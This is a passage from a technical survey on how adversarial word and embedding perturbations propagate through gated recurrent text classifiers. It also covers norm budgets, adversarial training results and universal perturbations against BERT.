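Both of the network's exponents are $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But the disturbance $(0, 1)$ becomes $(4, 0.5)$ after one word, $(4, 0.25)$ after two and $(3, 0.125)$ after three. It doesn't fall below a tenth of its original size until the tenth word. If an attacker changed a word near the end of the text, the network would amplify the disturbance fourfold, even though it is stable by the usual measure.

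### Four routes into an LSTM

Before later words can carry a disturbance forward, the changed word has to put it into the state. To see how this happens in an LSTM, hold the previous states fixed and differentiate the cell-state equation with respect to $x_t$. The embedding appears in the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate, so the result has three terms:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t} = \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1} \odot f_t \odot (1-f_t)\big)\, W_f}_{\text{forget gate}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\big(\tilde{c}_t \odot i_t \odot (1-i_t)\big)\, W_i}_{\text{input gate}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{diag}\big(i_t \odot (1-\tilde{c}_t^2)\big)\, W_c}_{\text{candidate}}$$

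The factor $f_t \odot (1-f_t)$ is the slope of $\sigma$ at the forget gate's current value. It peaks at 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 and approaches zero as the gate nears fully open or fully closed. Can and colleagues derive the same three terms for a change in the previous hidden state, replacing each $W$ with the corresponding $U$.

Through the forget gate, a change to one word can erase what earlier words contributed.

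The output gate provides a fourth route, which goes to the hidden state and bypasses the cell:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} = \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(c_t) \odot o_t \odot (1-o_t)\big)\, W_o + \mathrm{diag}\big(o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t))\big)\, \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}$$

A change that takes this route can still reach the cell state one word later, because the hidden state feeds all the gates of the next step.

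The forget route differs from the others in the size of its effect because its term contains $c_{t-1}$. The more the network has stored, the more a given drop in the gate removes. In an invented example, a cell entry is 4 and a changed word lowers the forget gate's pre-activation (the input to $\sigma$) from 2 to 1. The gate falls from 0.88 to 0.73, which removes 0.60 from the cell. With a cell entry of 0.5, the same change would remove only 0.07. The input gate's effect does not scale with the stored value. This gate multiplies a candidate between −1 and 1, so lowering it by the same amount can change the cell by at most 0.15.

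The classifier's output depends on the hidden state, which contains $\tanh(c_t)$ and not $c_t$, so the lost 0.60 may have little effect until later words arrive. If we ignore the new content, the cell entry is 3.52 without the attack and 2.92 with it. The $\tanh$ of these values is 0.998 and 0.994, a difference of only 0.004. If the next few words lower both entries by 3, the entries become 0.52 and −0.08, and the difference after the $\tanh$ grows to 0.56.

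### The same routes in a GRU

The GRU's state Jacobian, as Can and colleagues give it, is

$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(z_t) + \mathrm{diag}\big((1-z_t) \odot (1-\tilde{h}_t^2)\big)\, U_h \Big(\mathrm{diag}(r_t) + \mathrm{diag}\big(h_{t-1} \odot r_t \odot (1-r_t)\big)\, U_r\Big) + \mathrm{diag}\big((h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t) \odot z_t \odot (1-z_t)\big)\, U_z$$

The term $\mathrm{diag}(z_t)$ is the direct path along which the old state survives. The long middle term represents the candidate, which depends on the old state both directly and through the reset gate. The term with $U_z$ represents the update gate. For the effect of the current word, drop $\mathrm{diag}(z_t)$, because the word has no part in the direct path, and replace the weights on the old state with the weights on the embedding:

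$$B_t = \mathrm{diag}\big((1-z_t) \odot (1-\tilde{h}_t^2)\big) \Big(W_h + U_h\, \mathrm{diag}\big(h_{t-1} \odot r_t \odot (1-r_t)\big)\, W_r\Big) + \mathrm{diag}\big((h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t) \odot z_t \odot (1-z_t)\big)\, W_z$$

The update gate's term corresponds to the LSTM's forget route, but it contains the difference $h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t$ instead of the stored value. Both quantities lie between −1 and 1, so the difference can't exceed 2, and lowering the gate's pre-activation from 2 to 1 changes the state by at most 0.30. An LSTM has no such fixed limit, since its cell entries can grow by almost 1 with every word. This doesn't establish that GRUs are safer, because the LSTM's $\tanh$ compresses large cell values before the classifier uses them, and the weights after the last state can magnify or shrink any difference.

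The GRU also has a trade-off that the LSTM avoids. Its update gate controls both how much of the old state is kept and how much of the current word is written, so a gate near 1 preserves the old state and blocks the current word. If an altered word changes the candidate by 1, 30 words follow, and the gate stays at 0.98 throughout, the network writes 0.02 of the change and keeps 0.55 of that, which leaves 0.011 at the end. No constant gate value leaves much more. But if the gate is at 0.1 for the altered word and at 0.98 afterwards, 0.49 survives. An early word can strongly affect the last state only if the gate is low at that word and high after it. The gate depends on the word's embedding, so an attacker who changes the embedding can also help to lower the gate at that word.

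### The path through later words

Once the disturbance is in an LSTM's cell state, its direct path forward is a product of forget-gate values. With 30 values of 0.98, the product is 0.55. If one of them drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.056, so a single word can erase most of what the cell carried from earlier words. The disturbance also changes the hidden state, which affects later gates and so adds indirect paths through the recurrent weights. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* analyzes networks with several gates. Each unit has its own history of gate values, so the network may strongly damp a disturbance in some directions while preserving it in others, and the indirect paths mix the units.

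Such a mixture does not have to decay exponentially. If one unit has a factor of 0.8 and another has 0.98, their average after 30 words is 0.27, almost all of it due to the slower-decaying unit. From then on, the average falls at nearly that unit's rate. With many units and a wide range of factors, the decline can keep slowing. In *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2025) distinguishes exponential, power-law and logarithmic decay of the training signal and derives how much data a network would need in each case to learn a connection across a given distance. His theory is about learning, but slow decay would also give an attacker a usable gradient for words far from the end.

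### Slow modes in random networks

The routes above describe the effects of particular gate values. Can and colleagues studied the average effect of gates in large networks with random weights, using the eigenvalues of the state Jacobian. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. A vector with an eigenvalue near 1 is called a slow mode, because a disturbance along it barely changes from one step to the next.

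In their analysis, the GRU's update gate and the LSTM's forget gate both gather eigenvalues near 1. The effect strengthens as the random weights behind the gate become more spread out. Widely spread weights push the gate toward 0 or 1, so it acts like a switch, and a unit whose gate is at 1 copies its old value. For some fixed points of the GRU that would otherwise be unstable, this brings the largest eigenvalue down almost to 1, so disturbances there neither die out nor grow quickly.

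The remaining gates mainly control the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue. It grows with the spread of the weights in the GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's input and output gates, and grows less with the spread of the forget gate's weights. A gated network therefore has some gates that hold disturbances steady and others that can amplify them.

They derive different stability conditions for the two architectures. A GRU at rest, with all its states at zero, is stable if $r a < 1$, where $r$ is the reset gate's value and $a$ is the gain of the candidate's recurrent weights. The update gate's value doesn't affect this condition. For an LSTM at rest, the condition is $f + o\,i\,a < 1$, where $f$, $o$ and $i$ are the values of the forget, output and input gates. With the input and output gates at 0.5, a forget gate at 0.5 allows a gain of up to 2, but a forget gate at 0.98 allows only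 0.08. Long memory brings an LSTM close to instability because it adds new content on top of the old, whereas a GRU replaces part of its old state with new content.

These results leave out changing inputs, and training alters the dynamics, as Can and colleagues point out. The eigenvalues of a single step are also an imperfect guide to a product of many different steps. The results identify tendencies of the architecture, but only measurements on trained networks can show whether those tendencies persist after training.

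### Gates have to learn to keep early words

Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026), in *The RNN Homunculus*, measured the size of the gradient at each position during training. In their synthetic task, a network read a sequence of 100 symbols and reported whether the first and last differed. The networks were tiny, with 10 state entries in the gated ones. In one condition, all the training sequences had this form. In the other, 40% of them had the two symbols to be compared among the last ten, so that the network could learn the rule over a short distance.

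A GRU trained only on the long-distance sequences never did better than chance on new ones. The largest gradient that Fan and colleagues recorded for its early hidden states was about $10^{-12}$. A GRU trained on the mixed data reached 100% accuracy, and its largest early gradients were between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. LSTMs showed a difference in the same direction. Vanilla RNNs failed in both conditions, and their gradients remained much smaller at early positions than near the end.

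The successful GRU had also learned the gate pattern that preserves an early word. Its update gate was lower for important symbols, so it wrote them into its state, and higher for filler, so it copied the state forward. The failed GRU had the same equations, but its gate values for the two kinds of symbol were not clearly separated. Gates can let an early input keep its influence, but without suitable training a gated network may lose that influence as completely as a vanilla RNN does.

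The gradient figures come from single runs, and they are maxima over all of training, so they don't describe the finished network. They are also gradients with respect to hidden states, so an attacker perturbing the embeddings would have to multiply them by $B_t$, which may be small for a filler symbol. The figures support only the claim that, on this task, gated networks that solved the problem had passed much stronger signals between the end and the beginning of the sequence than the networks that failed.

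### A line of stable states

Classifying film and restaurant reviews differs from the synthetic task because the evidence is spread over the text, and a classifier can do well by adding it up. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, examined how trained networks add up this evidence. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, vanilla RNNs and a simpler gated design on three sets of reviews, then searched for states that barely change when the input is zero.

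In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 such states, which lay along a curve. A state near the curve moves quickly onto it and then stays almost where it is, so the curve is an approximate line attractor. Positive words push the state toward one end and negative words toward the other, while neutral words have little effect. The curve runs in roughly the same direction as the readout weights, so the state's position along it is in effect the network's running score for the review.

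To measure how long a push lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues converted each eigenvalue into a time constant, the number of words after which the push has fallen to 37% of its original size. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of around 100, and the rest had shorter ones. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, the slowest mode retains about 84% of a push, and a mode with a time constant of 100 words retains about 17%. A forget gate at a constant 0.98 gives a time constant of about 50 words.

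Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not attack their networks, but their results imply that a lasting disturbance would also change the output, because the network retains information along the same direction that changes its output. If an attacker could shift the running score by 0.02 at every word of a 175-word review, the shifts would accumulate to about 3.2 with a time constant of 1,000 words. If each word instead multiplied earlier shifts by 0.8, the total would never exceed 0.1. The network is somewhat protected against disturbances in other directions, because most of its modes fade within a few dozen words or less and do not affect the running score.

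This reasoning relies on a linear approximation around the stable states. The approximation was accurate to within about 10% for a single step of the LSTM, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and a fully linearised copy of the network classified reviews much worse than the original. The sum of 3.2 therefore indicates only the rough scale and should not be read as a prediction for a real review.

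The vanilla RNNs also had line attractors, so these do not depend on gates. One vanilla RNN trained on Yelp had an unstable oscillation as well, and its accuracy was 92.96%, against 95.05% for the LSTM and 95.84% for the GRU. A task that rewards adding up evidence seems to produce long memory in any architecture that can learn it. According to *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), the pattern extends to more than two classes. With $N$ unordered classes, the stable states form a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, which gives a disturbance more directions in which to last. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) relies on the same account to study networks that recognise what a user is asking for.

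### Words that change how later words count

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that a GRU trained on Yelp reviews does more than add up positive and negative words. It has a second mechanism for phrases like "not bad", which addition alone would score as negative. The word "not" pushes the state away from the line of stable states, into a region where the input Jacobian $B_t$ is different. A negative word read in that region has a more positive effect than usual. The state returns to the line over 5 to 10 words, and the change in $B_t$ fades with it.

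An attacker could exploit this by altering "not", which might move the running score very little at first yet reverse the contribution of the next few words. The disturbance travels through the state Jacobians for a few steps and then alters the product $B_t x_t$ for a word that the attacker has not changed. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo searched the 10,000 most common words for those that cause large changes in the input Jacobian. They found "not", "never" and "definitely", but also the less obvious "zero", "two" and "poisoning".

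Gates make a network more sensitive to context. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compared "awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome", all the gated networks gave clearly different scores, whereas a vanilla RNN gave nearly the same score each time. Shuffling the words of each review reduced the GRU's accuracy by about 4 percentage points and that of other gated networks by a similar amount, but made little difference to the vanilla RNN. This sensitivity lets a gated network interpret "not bad", but it also gives an attacker an additional way to change the output, by altering a word that affects how the network processes later ones. A vanilla RNN of this kind lacks this weakness because it is less sensitive to context, which also makes it misread negation.

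The GRU was also more sensitive to words at both ends of a review. Its initial state lies off the line, where it amplifies both positive and negative words, so the opening words affect the score more. A positive or negative word moves the score sharply when it arrives, but part of this effect is transient and fades over about 50 words, leaving a steady remainder. The last words also affect the score more because the review ends before the transient part of their effect has faded. Distance from the end therefore matters even in a network with very long memory, but far less than a constant factor of 0.8 would imply.

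### Protection or exposure

Gates can be seen as protecting a network, because the direct path in an LSTM or a GRU multiplies a disturbance by a number below 1. The disturbance therefore cannot grow exponentially along that path, as it would with a factor of 1.1. Growth has to come through the recurrent weights, and the update gate can bring even an unstable GRU close to the point where disturbances neither grow nor shrink. Gates can also be seen as exposing a network, because they keep early words influential, which gives an attacker more words to perturb and gradients that have not vanished.

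The readings conflict less than they seem to, because they compare gated networks with different vanilla RNNs. Gates tend to bring the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks at each word closer to 1. That makes a gated network less vulnerable than a vanilla RNN with a factor of 1.1, but more vulnerable than one with a factor of 0.8. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the vanilla RNNs had weak early gradients, so the gated networks that succeeded were more exposed. In the sentiment experiments, the vanilla RNNs also had long memory, and they differed from the gated networks mostly in how they handled context.

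The evidence suggests that gates do more to expose trained text classifiers to disturbances than to protect them, though gates are only partly responsible for the exposure. A network that retains nothing from the first half of a review is unaffected by changes there, but it also gets the review wrong if the opinion was in that half. An accurate network of any architecture must therefore let early words affect its output when they matter, and gates make this easier to learn. The best support for the view that gates protect a network comes from theory about random networks, and the theorems of Mikhaeil and colleagues show that gates do not guarantee this protection.

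The studies on both sides are limited because they measured dynamics and gradients, not attacks. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) did measure growth under attack. It followed adversarial perturbations with a radius of 0.0001 through a network and found that the difference had grown about 747-fold by the output. The ratio stayed fairly stable when the radius varied by three orders of magnitude. But that growth was across a network's layers, so it is weak evidence of how an LSTM carries a disturbance across words.

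### Saturated gates and misleadingly small gradients

A small input gradient is not a reliable sign of robustness, partly because gates can saturate. A gate is saturated when its value is so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in its pre-activation hardly move it. Fan and colleagues note that saturation weakens the signal from which a gate learns, because the gradient for its pre-activation contains the slope $z_t(1-z_t)$. The same slope appears in the input gradient, so saturation should also weaken the signal that guides an attack. This is an inference from the equations, since the paper's experiments concern training.

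When a cell entry is 4 and its forget gate has a pre-activation of 10, the gate is at 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.000045. Lowering the pre-activation by 10 would drop the gate to 0.5 and remove 2 from the cell, but the first-order approximation predicts a loss of only 0.0018. The gradient is accurate for tiny changes but underestimates the effect of this one by a factor of about 1,000. Whether an attacker can make such a large change depends on the weights $W_f$ and the perturbation budget, but a word substitution doesn't have to be small.

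When the input gate is saturated near 0, a word can have a small gradient even though replacing it would change the cell a lot. Suppose "the" gives the input gate a pre-activation of −6, which puts the gate at 0.0025, so the word writes almost nothing. Replacing "the" with a word that raises the pre-activation to 2 opens the gate to 0.88. If the candidate is 0.9, the cell entry changes by 0.79, while a linear estimate from the slope at "the" gives 0.02. An attacker who ranks words by gradient size might pass over this position, although a replacement there would work well. A defender who looks only at gradients would overlook it too.

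When a forget gate saturates at almost exactly 1, the gradient through the gate itself nearly vanishes, but the direct path from earlier cell states carries gradients almost unchanged. The current word then erases very little of the earlier cell state, so earlier words keep nearly all of their influence.

The $\tanh$ functions in the candidate and the hidden state also saturate, as shown by the disturbance of 0.60 that first appeared as 0.004. The loss saturates too. In a two-class model with the usual cross-entropy, the loss gradient is the gradient of the margin times the probability of the wrong class. When the network assigns a probability of 99.99% to the right answer, as it did for one of the reviews whose classification Deka and colleagues reversed, that factor is 0.0001. The fast gradient sign method ignores the size of the gradient, so it can still work as long as the computed gradient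 is not exactly zero. With 32-bit numbers, though, a gate with a pre-activation of 20 rounds to exactly 1, so its computed slope is 0 and the attack gets no information from that gate.

An attacker can avoid some of this by using the margin instead of the loss, by computing the gradient at a nearby point where the gates are less saturated, or by running the network on each candidate replacement word, which requires no gradient.

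## How the norm and dimension of embeddings set a perturbation's strength

The size of the perturbation an attacker can create with a given budget depends on the norm, the number of coordinates and the scale of the embeddings. Gates then influence how much of that perturbation remains at the end of the text.

### The largest first-order change

Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin with respect to all the embeddings of a text, joined into one vector. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by approximately $g \cdot \delta$, which the attacker wants to make as negative as the budget allows.

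Under an L2 budget, the length of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$. The product $g \cdot \delta$ equals $\lVert g \rVert_2 \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. The cosine cannot go below −1, so the margin can fall by at most

$$\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2, \quad \text{reached at} \quad \delta = -\epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$$

Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can treat each coordinate separately. Moving coordinate $k$ by $\epsilon$ against the sign of $g_k$ lowers the margin by $\epsilon |g_k|$. Adding up the coordinates gives

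$$\epsilon \sum_k |g_k| = \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries.

Both results follow from a general rule that the largest first-order change is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm of $g$ is the largest value of $g \cdot \delta$ when $\delta$ has size 1 in the original norm. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the L1 and L-infinity norms are duals of each other. An L1 limit of $\epsilon$ caps the total change across all coordinates, and the dual norm is the largest gradient entry in absolute value, so the best attack changes only the coordinate with that entry, by the full $\epsilon$.

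In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues tested how much of real vulnerability this rule explains. They trained image classifiers by several methods and attacked them with pixel changes of up to 0.5% of the brightness range. A network's average gradient norm almost determined how often the attack succeeded, regardless of how the network was trained. First-order effects therefore accounted for most of the vulnerability to changes this small, at least in image classifiers.

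### Thousands of small changes

The reviews that Papernot and colleagues attacked averaged 71 words, and each word's embedding had 128 numbers, giving an average of 9,088 coordinates per review. Suppose the margin's gradient is 0.05 or −0.05 at every coordinate, and the attacker moves each coordinate by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the margin. Each change lowers the margin by only 0.0005, but together they lower it by about 4.5, which is enough to reverse a prediction made with 98% confidence.

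With randomly chosen signs, most of the contributions would cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.048, or 95 times less.

Whether this perturbation counts as small depends on the norm. Its L-infinity norm is 0.01, its L2 norm is $0.01 \times \sqrt{9088} \approx 0.95$, and its L1 norm is about 91. With an L2 budget of 0.01 for the whole review, the attacker could shift the margin by only 0.048. To compare attacks across norms, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiply an L-infinity budget by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates, to get the matching L2 budget.

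The example assumes that every word has equally large gradients, which is often false in a recurrent network. Suppose instead that only the last ten words affect the output and that the gradient has the same L2 norm as before, about 4.8. Its 1,280 nonzero entries are then about 0.13 each. An L2 budget of 0.95 still allows a shift of 4.5, because the attacker can use all of it on those ten words. An L-infinity budget of 0.01 now allows a shift of only 1.7, because it limits each coordinate separately and changing the early words has no effect. A network that forgets early words can therefore look as vulnerable as one with long memory under an L2 budget, but much less vulnerable under an L-infinity budget.

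### The scale of the embeddings

Multiplying every embedding in a trained LSTM by 10 and dividing the four matrices that act on the embeddings by 10 leaves every product $Wx$ unchanged, so the network gives the same output for every text. But the gradient entries in the example fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the perturbation of 0.01 per coordinate now shifts the margin by 0.45 instead of 4.5. By this measure the network has become ten times more robust. Replacing words still has the same effect as before, because the distances between embeddings have grown tenfold while the gradient has shrunk tenfold.

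A network trained on perturbations of a fixed size could exploit this loophole by enlarging its embeddings, which is why Miyato and colleagues rescale them first. They replace each embedding $v_k$ with a normalised one:

$$\bar{v}_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j \big(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v)\big)^2$$

The square, the root and the division apply entry by entry, and $f_j$ is the frequency of word $j$ in the training texts. After normalisation, each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 over those texts. If training multiplies all the embeddings by 10, the normalisation cancels the change.

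Their perturbation is the L2 solution derived above, applied to the log-probability of the correct label $y$:

$$r = -\epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the sequence of normalised embeddings, whose fixed scale lets us work out how large a budget is. Miyato and colleagues compared their training methods on the IMDB film reviews at $\epsilon = 5$, with 256-dimensional embeddings and an average of 239 words per review. A normalised review of that length has an L2 norm of roughly $\sqrt{239 \times 256} \approx 247$, so the perturbation's norm is about 2% of the review's. Spread evenly, the perturbation would move each coordinate by 0.02 standard deviations.

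### Test error after training on perturbations

Miyato and colleagues used two forms of training. Adversarial training adds the loss on the perturbed review to the ordinary loss. Virtual adversarial training looks for the perturbation that changes the predicted probabilities most and penalises that change. It needs no labels, so it can also use IMDB's 50,000 unlabelled reviews. The table gives the percentage of unaltered test texts that the one-directional LSTMs misclassified.

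| Data | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec product reviews | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1 news articles | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes snippets | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |

On IMDB, random perturbations gave an error of 7.20% with labelled reviews alone and 6.78% with unlabelled ones added. The one setback was virtual adversarial training on Rotten Tomatoes, where the model trained on fewer than 10,000 labelled snippets and millions of unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled data dominated, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones.

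Adversarial training also rearranged the word embeddings. The cosine distance between "good" and "bad" rose from 0.361 to 0.463, and "bad" fell from third to nineteenth among the nearest neighbours of "good".

A model can make fewer mistakes on unaltered texts simply because it overfits less, so these error rates do not measure robustness. Miyato and colleagues came closer to testing robustness by tracking the loss on perturbed IMDB test reviews. Virtual adversarial training kept this loss lowest, whereas adversarial training eventually overfitted even on the task of resisting perturbations. But this was the average loss on the same kind of one-step perturbation used in training, so it cannot be used to determine how many labels an attacker could reverse.

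Results on clean text are also less consistent than the table suggests. In *Using Adversarial Examples in Natural Language Processing*, Bělohlávek, Plátek and colleagues trained bidirectional GRUs on eight datasets with the L-infinity version of the perturbation. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 67.2% on one question-answering task but fell from 73.8% to 68.3% on another. Results on Czech product reviews also got worse. The method helped mainly when a large model would otherwise have overfitted, and they interpret it as a form of regularisation, a technique that limits overfitting. They did not test the trained networks against attacks.

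### Later tests under attack

Dong, Ji and colleagues did test this kind of training against attacks in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021). They trained bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB and attacked 1,000 test reviews with two synonym-replacement methods, Genetic and PWWS. Genetic keeps a population of altered reviews and improves it over many rounds. PWWS ranks words by their importance to the prediction and replaces them one at a time.

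| Training | Accuracy without attack | Under Genetic | Under PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| L2 perturbations, after Miyato and colleagues | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Mixtures of the embeddings of allowed synonyms | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Training on L2 perturbations gave some protection, but the attacks still reversed most predictions. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, whereas Miyato and colleagues had found an improvement. One reason may be that Dong and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best accuracy under attack. They also adapted the original method by bounding the perturbation of each word separately instead of bounding the whole review.

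The weak protection makes sense if word replacements lie outside the region that training covers. Dong and colleagues tried radii between 0.1 and 1. *SemRoDe* (2024) describes a word replacement as a large shift in embedding space that differs for each pair of words, and the usual training perturbation of 0.5 as small in comparison. A larger radius is not a good solution, because a ball wide enough to contain every synonym also contains many points that correspond to no synonym, and a network that has to treat all of them alike loses useful information. The third method in the table avoids this by restricting perturbations to the region between real words.

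### One vector for every token

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each text. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification*, Gao and Oates (2019) looked for a single vector that would cause errors when added to every token (a word or piece of a word) of any text. They attacked BERT base, a transformer, so their results are not direct evidence about LSTMs or GRUs.

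They started from a vector of zeros and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the average loss over batches of training texts, shrinking it whenever its L2 norm exceeded $\epsilon$. They then added the finished vector to texts not used in the search. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, and QNLI, where it judges whether a sentence answers a question.

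| L2 norm of the vector | SST-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no perturbation) | 0.929 | 0.918 |
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.916 |
| 0.1 | 0.823 | 0.897 |
| 0.15 | 0.704 | 0.844 |
| 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.499 |

A random vector with a norm of 0.2 left accuracy at 0.931 and 0.915. All these norms were well below the average norm of a token embedding. On SST-2, the strongest vector left an average of about 84% of each token's five nearest neighbours unchanged.

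These norms apply to each token, and the norm for the whole text is larger. Adding a vector of length 0.2 to each of 25 tokens produces a perturbation of length $0.2 \times \sqrt{25} = 1$ for the whole text.

To a first-order approximation, adding such a vector $\delta$ to all $m$ token embeddings changes the score by $\delta \cdot (g_1 + \dots + g_m)$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$. If the gradients have equal length, their sum is $m$ times as long as one of them when they all point the same way, but only $\sqrt{m}$ times as long when they are at right angles. For the same $\delta$ to work on different texts, the sums for those texts must also point in similar directions.

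There is some reason to expect this in a recurrent sentiment classifier, because every word enters through the same matrices and the trained networks described earlier kept a running score along one direction of their state space. Shifting embeddings in one direction might therefore raise that score at most words, although a word such as "not" would alter the effect for a few steps. This inference needs to be tested on an LSTM or GRU.

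The accuracies also suggest a limit to what one vector can do. On a two-class task with equally common labels, a vector that always pushes toward the same class can reduce accuracy only to 0.5, because it makes texts that already belong to that class easier to classify. The lowest accuracies, 0.585 and 0.499, fit this pattern. The vector may have made BERT give nearly the same answer to every text rather than reverse each answer.

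Gao and Oates also tried giving every token in the vocabulary its own trained vector. This attack was weaker than the one using a single shared vector, reducing QNLI accuracy only to 0.908, even though it could match that attack by making all its vectors identical. It was probably weaker because many tokens are rare, so their individual vectors received little training, whereas the shared vector was trained on every token.

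### Attacks built for one embedding dimension

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, studied how embedding dimension affects attacks on LSTMs. They trained ten classifiers on IMDB and ten on Twitter messages, with embedding dimensions from 100 to 1,100. Their attack finds important words without gradients, by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the prediction changes. It then replaces the most important words with near-synonyms until the label changes. They tested every set of altered texts on all ten classifiers for the same dataset, and on ensembles of three or five classifiers with different dimensions, which voted on the label.

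| Accuracy | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Single models, unaltered texts | 91–95% | 78.6–82.0% |
| Single models, texts altered to fool that model | 22–33% | 56.4–67.0% |
| Single models, texts altered to fool another model | 68–86% | 65.0–74.8% |
| Ensembles, unaltered texts | 95–97% | 80.8% |
| Ensembles, altered texts | 64–86% | 67.8–74.4% |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that attacks are effective only on models with the embedding dimension for which they were built. On IMDB, the attacks are much more effective on those models, but the altered texts also reduced the other models' accuracy. The difference is much smaller on Twitter.

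The experiment does not show that dimension causes the gap, because each dimension had only one classifier, with its own embeddings and training run. It lacked a second classifier of the same dimension, trained from a different random start, as a control. If texts altered to fool the first classifier did not fool the second, dimension would not be the explanation.

The published figures suggest that attacks transfer no better between models with similar embedding dimensions. If dimension mattered, texts altered to fool a model with 1,000 numbers per word should work better on models with 950 or 1,050 than on one with 100. Averaged over the attacks built for the five largest IMDB models, the other four large models scored 77.8% and the five small ones scored 78.5%. That 0.7-point difference is negligible beside the gap of about 50 points between matched and unmatched models.

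A simpler explanation is that the attack stops as soon as the target's label changes, so the altered text may lie just across that model's decision boundary. Another model with a slightly different boundary will often still classify it correctly. The attack also takes its synonyms from a separate set of word vectors, which stays the same whatever the target's embedding dimension.

The ensembles' success therefore probably comes from combining different models and may depend little on their dimensions. The gain is also modest, since an ensemble did about as well on altered texts as a single model that the attacker had not targeted. The three-model ensemble on IMDB did worst, at 64% to 68%, on texts altered to fool the models with dimensions 100, 500 and 1,000, presumably because those models were its members. The targeted member is usually wrong, so the majority vote is normally correct only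 if both other members are right.

A more serious weakness is that the attacker never targeted an ensemble. The attack needs only a model's output probabilities, so an attacker could query the whole ensemble and keep replacing words until the majority vote changed. Accuracy under that attack would be the relevant measure of the defence.

### Vulnerability and the number of input dimensions

A different claim about dimension is that inputs with more coordinates make a network more vulnerable. In the example above, the shift of 4.5 came from adding up 9,088 small effects, so doubling the number of coordinates would seem to double the shift. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this overlooks how engineers set the weights. To keep a unit's total input at a steady size, they make the typical starting weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{d}$ for a unit with $d$ inputs. Under an L-infinity budget,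 the $d$ contributions then add up to about

$$\epsilon \times d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \epsilon \sqrt{d}$$

Four times as many inputs would double the shift. Under a fixed L2 budget, the same calculation predicts no growth, because the gradient's L2 norm does not depend on $d$. The shift would grow with $\sqrt{d}$ only if the L2 budget did too.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of image networks before training. They then enlarged images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a network for each size. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew with $\sqrt{d}$, and vulnerability increased with it, while accuracy stayed the same. Strong enough adversarial training removed the dependence on size but somewhat reduced accuracy.

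The proof does not cover LSTMs or GRUs. It assumes that different layers have independent weights, but an unfolded recurrent network uses the same weights in every layer. It also assumes units that output either zero or their unchanged input, whereas LSTMs and GRUs use gates and $\tanh$ functions. The argument still seems reasonable for a single step. With normalised embeddings and starting weights scaled in the same way, increasing the embedding dimension from 128 to 512 would double how far an L-infinity perturbation can move a gate's pre-activation.

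Adding words differs from adding dimensions to each word's embedding because extra words give the attacker a larger total shift only if the network retains the effects of early ones, as in the running-score example. The number of coordinates, 9,088, is therefore a poor guide to vulnerability without knowledge of the network's memory and readout.

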